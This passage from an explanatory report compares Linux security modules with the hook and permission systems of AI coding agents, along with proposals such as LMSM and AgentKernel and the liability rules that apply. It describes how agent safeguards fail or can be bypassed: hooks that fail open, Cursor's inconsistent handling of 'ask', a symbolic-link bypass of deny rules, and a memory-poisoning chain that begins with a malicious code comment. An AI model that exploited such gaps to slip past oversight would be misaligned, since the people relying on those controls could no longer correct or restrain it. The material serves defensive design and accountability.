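2. It creates a set of rules that names the kinds of access to restrict, such as writing to files. The kernel will refuse these everywhere unless a rule makes an exception.
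3. It adds the exceptions, such as a project folder where writing is allowed.
4. It applies the rules to itself. Programs it starts afterwards inherit them, and none of these programs can remove them.

The developer writes these rules once, and they work on both Fedora and Ubuntu if the kernel has Landlock enabled. The application needs no help from an administrator because Landlock only lets it give up access. But older kernels support fewer kinds of restriction, so the developer has to choose whether the application runs on them with less protection or doesn't run at all. Landlock also doesn't restrict a malicious program that never applies rules to itself, unless the program that starts it applies them first, as Codex's original sandbox did.

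### One event in three formats

Agent runtimes lack even a common hook interface like the kernel interface that SELinux and AppArmor share. The table shows how a hook can check a shell command in Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. It draws on Anthropic's documentation, Cursor's *Hooks* and Google's *Hooks reference*.

| | Claude Code | Cursor | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
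| Event | PreToolUse | beforeShellExecution | BeforeTool |
| How to select shell commands | Match the tool name "Bash" | The event covers only shell commands | Match the tool name "run_shell_command" |
| Where the hook finds the command | Inside "tool_input" | In "command", at the top level | Inside "tool_input" |
| Field that holds the decision | "permissionDecision" | "permission" | "decision" |
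| Decisions | "allow", "deny", "ask", "defer" | "allow", "deny", "ask" | "allow", "deny" |
| Exit code 2 | Blocks the command | Blocks the command | Blocks the command |
| Most other error codes | The call continues by default | The call continues by default | The call continues with a warning |

The most serious difference is in what the decisions do. Cursor's documentation lists "ask" as a valid answer for shell commands, but according to a reply in *The cursor hooks did not execute as expected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, hooks enforced only "deny", which was a known bug. If the user had set Cursor to run everything, a command could run even though the hook had requested approval. The documentation for agent-hooks-bridge, an open-source translator for hooks, reports that some releases of Cursor 2 treated "ask" as "deny", while Cursor 3 treated it as "allow", at least up to version 3.2.16.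 Updating Cursor could therefore turn a refusal into an approval without any change to the hook.

In *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks*, another user, ragnoroct, asked Cursor to let hooks override its lists of allowed commands. The same issue came up in the LSM debate over authoritative hooks.

Identical field names can also hide differences. Gemini CLI measures a hook's "timeout" in milliseconds, while Codex measures it in seconds. A developer who copies a timeout of 30 from Codex to Gemini CLI gives the script 30 milliseconds, which may not be enough for it to start. When a hook rewrites a call, Gemini CLI merges the new arguments with the model's original ones. Codex replaces all the arguments of an MCP tool call, so a hook that returns only the argument it changed would lose the rest.

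### Convergence on Claude Code's vocabulary

Some vendors have adopted Anthropic's names. Codex has an event called PreToolUse, uses "Bash" for shell commands and accepts a refusal in the same structure as Claude Code. OpenAI also uses Claude Code's variable names to tell plugin hooks where their files are, so that existing plugins keep working.

Cursor can run Claude Code hooks directly. According to Cursor's *Third Party Hooks*, Cursor loads them from Claude Code's settings files by default, then translates the names of events and tools. A team with a Claude Code hook in its project may therefore get the same check in Cursor without extra work.

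Not every check survives the move:

- Cursor has no equivalent of Claude Code's PermissionRequest event or its Glob tool, which finds files by name. A hook that depends on either will not run.
- In May 2026, OpenAI warned that Codex's PreToolUse event did not catch all shell calls and missed web searches altogether. OpenAI called the event a guardrail, not a complete enforcement boundary.
- In Claude Code, a hook cannot approve a call that the settings forbid. GitHub's *CLI hooks reference* describes an event for Copilot's command-line agent, also named permissionRequest, that runs before the permission rules. An approval there skips the normal procedure, so copying a hook that merely saved users from prompts could give it more power than its author intended.

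The sample Claude Code configuration in Cursor's documentation selects the tool name "Shell", but Claude Code uses "Bash", so the hook would work in Cursor but never fire in Claude Code. In *Gaps in claude-code SessionStart support*, the user James also reported two gaps in how Cursor read hook output. A reply confirmed that Cursor rejected plain text and did not recognise Claude Code's spelling of one field.

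*The Agent Hook Convergence* (Vaughan, June 2026) described five coding agents that had arrived at similar hook designs without a standard. Vaughan thought a function of fewer than twenty lines could reconcile the input formats of four of them. Such a function may be enough to rename fields, but it cannot reconcile events that cover different calls or approvals that carry different authority. Vaughan's comparison gives field names for Gemini CLI that differ from those in Google's reference, which suggests that the function would be easy to get wrong.

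### What a translator can repair

Checkmarx (2026), a software security company, publishes a library that lets developers write one check for seven agents. The developer compiles the check into a program and registers it with each agent. When an agent is about to run a command, the following happens:

1. The agent starts the program with an argument that identifies the agent and the event.
2. The library converts the agent's message into a common record.
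3. The developer's function reads this record and returns a decision, such as a refusal with a reason.
4. The library converts the decision into the form that the agent expects.

For most agents, the last step produces JSON. Windsurf accepts only an exit code, so the library has to block by returning code 2. GitHub Copilot needs two translations because its VS Code extension and command-line agent use different formats.

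A translator cannot add a refusal that the agent does not support. For example, a company may want to stop prompts that contain passwords. The function can return a refusal for all seven agents, but Copilot's command-line agent does not process hook output for submitted prompts. The password still goes to the model, even though the developer's code and the translation are both correct.

The translator sometimes has to change the decision instead. Because Cursor does not reliably honour "ask", agent-hooks-bridge changes it to "deny" for recent versions. This is safer for dangerous commands, but the user can no longer approve legitimate ones. Developers can turn the conversion off and keep Cursor's original behaviour.

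Checkmarx's library also fails open if it cannot read an agent's message. It logs an error and exits with code 0, without returning a decision. Checkmarx warns that a change in an agent's format could silently disable the check. Claude Code's "onFailure" option would not help, because code 0 means the hook succeeded. The library therefore needs its own option to fail closed, and somebody has to watch its error log.

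### The OpenHook envelope

A translator must first identify which agent sent a message. agent-hooks-bridge can take this from a setting; otherwise, it infers the agent from distinctive fields, such as one that holds Cursor's version number. OpenHook's *Introduction* proposes a common JSON envelope that would make this inference unnecessary by naming the agent, along with the OpenHook version, event type, time and session. Event-specific details go in a separate field, and vendors can add extensions.

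A common layer would help monitoring software. Cursor identifies a session by "conversation_id" and Cline by "taskId", for instance, so a program that collects records from both needs separate code for each.

OpenHook would do less for safety checks. Version 0.1 requires only an end-of-session event. An agent could comply without sending any hook an event before running a shell command, let alone allowing the hook to block it. A common safety format would have to require an event before each action and specify how the runtime must handle the hook's response.

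### AARM: requirements for vendors

The specification *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, February 2026) requires a compliant system to intercept an action before it runs, track what the agent has already done, compare the action with policy and the user's intent, enforce a decision, and keep a record that reveals tampering.

AARM sorts actions by how much context a decision needs:

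- The system always blocks a forbidden action, such as deleting a production database.
- It blocks some normally permitted actions because of what came before. An agent may read customer records and may send email, but not send email to an outsider straight after reading the records.
- It allows some normally forbidden actions because the user asked for them. Deleting database records is reasonable after a request to clean up test data.
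- It defers an action if the context is unclear, such as a change of passwords outside the usual maintenance period.

Errico wants to publish common requirements before vendors settle on incompatible proprietary designs. Customers could then compare products against one list. The specification allows four ways to build a system: a gateway between the agent and its tools, code inside the agent application, monitoring in the kernel, or an integration supplied by the agent's vendor.

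Current hooks would struggle to meet the whole AARM specification, which has five decisions: allow, deny, modify, defer, and ask for stronger authorisation. Claude Code's hooks offer something close to each, although "defer" works only when a program is running the agent. Gemini CLI's hooks can allow, deny and modify a call but cannot defer it or ask the user. A vendor could supply the missing decisions elsewhere in the product, but a customer's hook could not request them.

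Common requirements also don't guarantee that rules can move between products. Errico cites the precedent of SIEM products, which collect and analyse security logs. These products do similar jobs, but their query languages differ, so customers often have to rewrite their detection rules when they change vendor. AARM could have the same result unless vendors also agree on the messages and the policy language.

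### Language Model Security Modules

*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan et al., August 2026) applies LSM's division between checkpoint and policy to language models. Its system, LMSM, works inside the software that runs a model, not at the tool call. It is meant to stop the model from giving users restricted content, such as instructions for breaking into a computer.

Researchers can detect some harmful content from activations, the numbers a model computes while it generates text. One method is a probe, a small classifier trained on these numbers. A detector still needs other software to act on its result, and this is harder than it sounds because a server processes many users' requests together. LMSM takes on three duties for every detector:

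- It keeps each measurement with the request it came from, even when the server moves requests around.
- It runs the checks that the policy declares and records whether each one took place.
- It holds the response until the required checks are complete, then releases it, replaces it with a refusal or stops it.

Operators can change the detector or the policy without rebuilding this shared path. The rules are restrictive, like most LSM hooks. If a required check fails to run, the user gets a refusal. Before accepting requests, LMSM also checks that the server can supply everything the policy needs, and does not start if the server cannot.

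To test whether the first duty mattered, the team stored the detectors' data by position in the server's batch instead of by request, and stopped clearing it for new requests. With the same detectors and rules, one policy then changed 904 of its 1,704 decisions and released 878 responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, that it had previously refused. In 37,488 runs with the normal design, the team found no data reaching the wrong request.

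The main results come from Qwen3-4B, a fairly small model, with two probe-based policies. One checks once, after 64 generated tokens (short pieces of text), and the other checks after every token.

| Measure | No enforcement | One check at token 64 | Check after every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 39.4% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 43.2% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
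| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The HarmBench figures depend on which judge rates the responses. HarmBench's own classifier rated 50.1% of responses harmful without enforcement and 8.4% with the single check. The reduction is still large, but a success rate of 3.3% may be too optimistic. On XSTest, the single check adds about two refusals per 100 harmless requests that look suspicious. The same policy intervened in 2.2% of 3,042 ordinary requests.

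The protected server kept at least 96% of its normal throughput. With simpler ways of connecting the detectors, it kept between 17% and 85%. Operators are more likely to leave a check switched on if it slows the server less.

LMSM protects less than its name might suggest. It does not have the kernel's isolation, so its operator must trust the server software, the detectors and the policy. The tests covered single requests, not long conversations or malicious instructions in tool results, and included no attacks designed to evade a particular detector. The implementation supports one version of one serving engine and cannot split a model across several processors, as operators of large models commonly do. Customers who can use a model only through another company's service cannot install LMSM.

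The system is still good evidence that different detectors can share a reliable enforcement path, because the team connected probes and two kinds of published interpretability tool. But one team wrote all the connections, whereas agent vendors would have to agree on an interface and maintain it as their products change.

### AgentKernel: a mandatory layer

Zou, Guo and colleagues think a common hook format would leave the main problem unsolved. *AgentKernel* (September 2026) argues that agents need an operating system layer they cannot bypass. Many current controls are optional, run in the same process as the agent, or inspect a tool's arguments without controlling the programs it starts.

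Their example begins with a malicious comment on a proposed code change. One agent reads the comment and saves a summary in its memory. Another later treats the summary as trustworthy and releases harmful code. A check on the final command would probably allow it if releasing code was that agent's normal job.

AgentKernel would check an agent's identity, inputs, memory and actions. The agent could reach models, tools and stored data only through three adapters. When several policies apply, AgentKernel would combine them as Linux combines stacked modules, so the agent could do only what the developer, the operator and the current context all allow.

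Before a tool starts, AgentKernel would turn the combined permissions into a list of allowed files and connections for the kernel to enforce. Any program the tool starts would have the same limits.

All this depends on the agent having no other route to the protected resources. If a developer leaves a password in a file the agent can read, the agent may be able to contact a service without using the adapters, in which case the layer is not actually mandatory. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and make whoever deploys the system responsible for closing such routes.

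The paper criticises Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit for sharing a process with the agent, yet says that developers could embed AgentKernel as a library, which would put it in the agent's process too. The paper argues that AgentKernel's guarantee would survive because the agent would have no direct credentials. But something outside the shared process would have to keep those credentials from the agent, and that component would then provide much of the protection.

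The AgentKernel paper supports its design with a security analysis, not an experiment, and leaves formal proofs for later. The system's kernel checks rely on BPF, which has limited support on macOS and Windows. It uses one registry to certify agents' identities, and anyone who stole the registry's signing key could forge them. These are reasons to test a small version before asking vendors to adopt the whole system.

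### What vendors have adopted

Tools that share hook conventions have mostly copied Claude Code's. Cursor supports them directly and Codex shares many of them, but Cursor and Google also document their own event names and response formats. Vaughan found no formal standard for hooks in June 2026, and the proposals since then have not become one.

Foundations have made more progress on the connection between agents and tools. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. MCP does not standardise what the runtime must check before it calls an outside tool, and it does not cover a built-in shell tool. According to Vaughan, MCP's 2026 roadmap includes audit logs and policy enforcement for companies, which could help with outside tools but would still not cover the built-in shell tool.

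A market for security products that use agent hooks has developed without a standard, because each vendor can support several agents by writing adapters. Cursor, for example, lists partners including Semgrep, Snyk and 1Password that use its hooks to scan code, inspect MCP calls and manage passwords. But the lack of a standard makes the products harder to compare, and customers have to find out which refusals work in which agent.

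### The risk of sharing a flaw

A shared interface can spread a mistake to everyone who uses it. When LSM lacked a hook for certain io_uring commands, no module could check them. But adding one hook gave every module a place to do so. With separate interfaces, each project would have had to find and fix the gap itself, and some might never have noticed it.

Sharing code is riskier than sharing a format. If seven agents use one translation library, a bug in its message parser can disable checks in all of them, whereas a bug in one vendor's own implementation of a shared format need not affect the others. An event missing from the standard would still affect every vendor, so the standard should be short enough for outsiders to review and come with tests that each vendor can run.

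A good first version could require one event before every tool call, carrying the complete arguments, a refusal that the runtime must obey, and a choice of what happens if the hook fails. It should also copy LMSM's check at start-up. A hook would declare what it needs, such as the ability to ask the user, and the runtime would refuse to start a session if it could not provide that. agentseam already grades what each agent's hooks can enforce, but an administrator has to look up the grade, whereas the start-up check would be automatic.

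## Who is responsible when a check is missing

When an agent takes a harmful action unchecked, someone has to find and repair the fault. Who can do that depends on why the check was missing.

### Four kinds of gap

| Gap | Example in Linux | Example with agents | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checkpoint exists | For a time, no hook covered commands sent to drivers through io_uring | In May 2026, Codex's PreToolUse event missed web searches | The kernel's developers; the runtime's vendor |
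| The checkpoint exists but does not fire | The kernel rechecked permission for ordinary reads, but not for files mapped into memory | Docker Agent skips some hooks on calls it approves automatically | The same developers, or the customer if a setting is the cause |
| The policy is wrong | An administrator gives a web server access to too many files | A list of safe commands includes one that can send data out | Whoever wrote the policy |
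| Nobody installed a policy | A kernel includes LSM but runs no major module | A runtime supports hooks, but the customer has none | The administrator or customer; the distributor or vendor, by changing the default |

A customer cannot write a hook for an event that the runtime never fires. They can only report the gap to the vendor and restrict the agent some other way in the meantime, such as by cutting off its network access. If a bank limits its agent's payments, the vendor can make sure the bank's hook runs before every payment, but only the bank knows whether the limit should be $1,000 or $10,000.

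Responsibility is harder to assign when a checkpoint exists but does not run, as with Docker Agent, where the vendor designed the exception and the customer chose which event to use.

### How Linux divides the work

Most of these repairs have an owner in kernel development. Subsystem maintainers are each responsible for one part of the kernel, such as networking, including the code that needs checks. Moore, the LSM maintainer, is responsible for the hooks. The developers of SELinux, AppArmor and the other modules are responsible for the logic that applies a policy.

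Distributions choose which modules to include and enable, and administrators configure them. Whoever builds the kernel can leave out even the framework. According to Smalley and colleagues, a special file lists the active modules, so an administrator can at least see whether one is missing.

*ANN: new LSM guidelines* (Moore, 2023) sets out what the maintainers expect of a new hook. Its behaviour must be general enough for other modules to use, its author must document it, and at least one module in the official kernel must make meaningful use of it. Modules from outside the kernel do not count, and neither does BPF LSM, because it only passes requests on. This rule keeps out hooks that nobody needs, but it also means that a company that finds a real gap in the checks has to persuade the developers of an existing module to care about it.

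The requirements for a new module are heavier:

- The authors must commit to maintaining it for an extended period, even if they change jobs or their employer loses interest.
- It must differ enough from existing modules, in its security model or in how people use it, to justify the extra work.
- Its documentation must describe the threats it addresses and how it reduces them.
- It must come with a public test suite and have no known defects when its authors submit it.
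- Its authors must be able to support any interface that users see for at least 20 years.

An earlier message in the same discussion, *ANN* (2023), had warned that a change of employer or product plans could leave a module without a maintainer. The demand for documentation is older. *Linux Security Module Development*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, explains that a stated purpose lets people compare a module's code with its goals and helps distributions choose between modules. A company buying an agent hook could reasonably ask its supplier for the same things, especially the test suite and the commitment to maintenance.

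### Whether gaps lasted

Under this division of work, developers have been good at fixing reported gaps but worse at finding them. The LSM developers fixed most of the faults that the IBM researchers found in 2002, and the missing hook for io_uring commands arrived within months of Moore's complaint. But io_uring went about two years without any LSM hooks.

Schaufler (2019) described in *New LSM hooks* how such gaps arise. A developer speeds up an ordinary feature in a way that bypasses the usual hooks. Somebody then proposes a hook to fix this, usually with one module in mind and often without copying the LSM mailing list, so the people most likely to notice a problem may hear about it late.

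Moore's rules do not solve this, because they apply to people who propose hooks and modules. They do not require the developer of a new kernel feature to consider whether it needs a hook. Owners can also disagree, as they did over user namespaces, where Torvalds had to choose between the subsystem and LSM maintainers. An agent vendor has a simpler task because one company controls both the tools and the events that check them. It could refuse to release a new tool until a test shows that its event fires.

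### Who decides that a kernel bug is a security flaw

A CVE identifier is a public number for a known security flaw, which lets vendors and customers confirm that they are discussing the same one. Since February 2024 the kernel's developers have assigned these numbers for Linux themselves. Under the rules in Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, responsibility passes along a chain:

1. Developers fix a bug and add the fix to a stable version of the kernel.
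2. The CVE team assigns a number if the bug might have affected security.
3. Only the maintainers of the affected subsystem can dispute or change it.
4. If a flaw exists only in a distribution's modified or outdated kernel, the distribution has to assign the number.
5. Users decide whether the flaw matters on their own systems.

The kernel CVE team does not judge how severe a flaw is for users, because it cannot know how they have set up their computers. In *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*, team member Jones (2024) gives the example of a flaw that is unreachable on one platform and trivial to exploit on another. For the first full release, all three members reviewed every patch. A patch received a number if all three voted for it, and a second review if only two did. By June 2024 the team had assigned 863 numbers from 16,514 changes, or about 5%, and withdrawn 65 after objections.

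Some distributors complained that reviewing so many CVEs would overwhelm their security teams. Jones replied that the old practice of copying only the fixes with CVE numbers had missed hundreds of security fixes. Kroah-Hartman said the kernel project became the largest issuer of CVEs in 2025 (LWN, *Kroah-Hartman*, 2025).

The argument resumed in July 2026, when the kernel team published 432 CVEs in about 31 hours. Peter Gutmann complained on a security mailing list that nobody could tell which ones mattered without analysing them all. He added that many specialised devices never receive a new kernel anyway. Marcus Meissner of the Linux company SUSE replied in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* that the team had already issued more than 4,500 CVEs in 2024 and 2025, and that SUSE had coped by automating much more of its work.

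The system gives distributors and users more work, but it makes repairs visible. It is less useful for finding missing checks, because the team normally assigns a number only after a fix exists. An administrator could install every fix on the list and still run a kernel that has no hook for a new feature.

### What agent vendors assign to their users

Agent vendors leave much of the responsibility to customers. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they are "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". Companies that host Anthropic's cloud sessions on their own machines must provide the isolation and network limits. Anthropic checks MCP connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but does not audit the security of any MCP server.

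The duty to review commands made most sense when Claude Code asked about each one. According to a later version of Anthropic's security guide, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode by default. Permission prompts are therefore no longer the default there, and Anthropic's classifier does more of the checking.

When a script runs Claude Code without a person present, the user is responsible for more of the checking. According to Anthropic, Claude Code treats the project folder as trusted in these sessions and runs any hooks it contains. Anthropic tells users to review an unfamiliar project's settings first or turn its hooks off.

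The contracts place more responsibility on users than the guides do. In the October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, users accept responsibility for all actions Claude takes for them. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make business customers responsible for deciding whether the model's output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for features that third parties supply through its services.

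OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make users responsible for the actions of its "dots and related agentic features". Users must also set suitable limits and provide oversight that matches the possible consequences. The clause does not name Codex. OpenAI says people use third-party apps at their own risk. It also will not cover a business customer's intellectual-property claims if the customer disabled relevant safety features.

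Anthropic also limits how much it would have to pay. The last row comes from Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*.

| Customer | Most that Anthropic would normally owe |
|---|---|
| Businesses and API users | The fees they paid in the previous 12 months |
| Individual users | Their payments over the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater |
| Businesses using a beta service | Their fees for the previous 12 months or $1,000, whichever is less |

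A company that pays $3,000 a month could therefore recover at most $36,000, even if an agent's mistake cost it $500,000. The commercial terms also exclude compensation for lost data and profits. The consumer terms include a notice that some countries do not allow such limits.

### How Anthropic has handled published faults

Anthropic asks people who find a security flaw in Claude Code to report it privately and allow time for a fix. Several advisories describe what happens after such a report.

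GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (October 2025) described a fault in the rules that forbid Claude Code from reading particular files. A rule could fail if the agent reached the file by another name. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (February 2026) described the same kind of fault, which suggests that the first fix did not cover every case. The LSM developers had avoided this problem by attaching labels to files rather than to their names.

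Another fault, according to GitLab, let a malicious project pass as one the user had already trusted, so its hooks could run at once without the usual trust check. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026), published on 24 April, rated the fault high severity. In a separate case reported by GitLab, the check worked, but its warning did not make clear that accepting it would let Claude Code run files from the folder without asking again. Anthropic rewrote the warning.

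Anthropic issued the fix each time. People with automatic updates received it automatically, while those who update by hand had to install it. People who get Claude Code from a distribution also rely on its packagers. Nixpkgs Security Tracker's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* shows volunteer packagers for the NixOS distribution following up on the February fault, which Anthropic had fixed in version 2.1.7.

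The advisories do not give the dates Anthropic received the reports, so they do not show how quickly it responded. They do show an advantage of built-in controls, because Anthropic could fix its own permission rules for most users at once but could not have fixed a customer's faulty script.

### Duties under EU law

Three EU laws affect who has to prevent or pay for such failures. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that companies supply commercially in the EU, which would normally include a downloadable coding agent. The manufacturer must take care that third-party components, including free ones, do not compromise the product's security. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the component's maintainer and deal with the problem in its own product.

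Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027, including a requirement that products be secure by default.

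The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source software meant for commercial use. They must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they do not face fines. The Act normally does not cover a volunteer who publishes a free hook, but a company that builds the hook into a commercial product must check it.

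The new Product Liability Directive, which concerns compensation, treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without having been careless. A contract cannot remove this liability. Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Only individuals can claim, and the Directive does not cover data used for professional purposes. A company whose agent deletes its sales records would have to rely on its contract or on other national law.

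The AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it in their work. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's operation and assign competent people to oversee it. A deployer who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one can become subject to the provider's duties.

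An ordinary coding assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, but an employer might use the same runtime to sort job applications. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

### Standards and liability in the United States

The US relies more on voluntary standards and state law to govern agents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked for public comments on agent security in January 2026 and announced an agent standards initiative in February. A court may use voluntary standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done, though the standards do not create liability by themselves.

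California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in court that they are not liable for harm because the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or that somebody else was partly at fault, so the law leaves the court to divide responsibility between the companies.

### A hook that crashes

Suppose a company buys a hook from a security vendor to stop Claude Code from deleting its production database. The hook crashes while reading an unusually long command. Claude Code shows an error notice and, by default, continues. The normal permission check also lets the command through, and the company loses its customer records.

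The checkpoint existed and the runtime fired the event, but no decision came back. Three parties could have prevented the loss. The security vendor could have tested the hook with long commands. The company could have set "onFailure" to "block". Anthropic could have made blocking the default for hooks that check tool calls.

The company would probably bear most of the loss under its contracts. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude compensation for lost data, and the security vendor's may too. If the company sued in California, neither Anthropic nor the vendor could defend itself by blaming the agent's autonomy, but each could point to the setting the company had left unchanged.

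The Cyber Resilience Act would treat the hook as the security vendor's product if the vendor sold it in the EU. Anthropic's duty to check components would probably not cover the hook, because the customer added it. From December 2027, a regulator might ask whether a runtime that continues after a failed safety check is secure by default. The answer is uncertain because a customer may also use hooks for harmless chores where continuing makes sense. If an attacker had deliberately crashed the hook, the security vendor would already have had to report the vulnerability within 24 hours of learning of the attack.

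The company could not claim under the Product Liability Directive, but an individual who lost personal files in the same way might be able to, if the product was new enough. That person could claim against the security vendor for a defective hook. A claim against the runtime's vendor would be harder because, according to the Directive's introductory text, a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making it possible to connect one. The person would have to show that the runtime itself was defective.

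All these arguments depend on records of what happened. Codex can export logs of tool calls and approval decisions, but OpenAI leaves this off by default, so a company that wants these records has to turn it on before anything goes wrong.

### Concentrating responsibility or sharing it

The crash supports the case for built-in controls. If one company supplies the checkpoint and the policy and decides what happens after a failure, customers know whom to ask for a fix, and the company can't blame somebody else's script. It also has more reason to choose a safe default. Codex's built-in reviewer blocks an action if the review breaks or times out, whereas a broken hook usually lets the action run.

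Building a control into the product usually leaves its repair to one vendor, but it does not make that vendor pay when the control fails. Anthropic's limits on liability apply to its own permission rules as much as to anything a customer adds. Relying on a single vendor can also leave everyone waiting if it is slow to fix a fault.

Hooks let customers meet duties that they cannot hand to the vendor. An employer that uses a high-risk AI system must arrange human oversight, and a hook can send each rejection of an applicant to a trained employee. A bank may need to have two people approve a large payment and keep a record that proves they did. An auditor can inspect the hook's script.

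A customer can meet such a duty only if the runtime fires the event every time and blocks the action when the hook refuses it. The customer cannot fix a failure in either step, so it makes sense to hold the vendor responsible for both, even when the customer wrote the policy. Responsibility for a hook crash is harder to assign, because the customer chose the hook but the vendor chose what happens when it fails.
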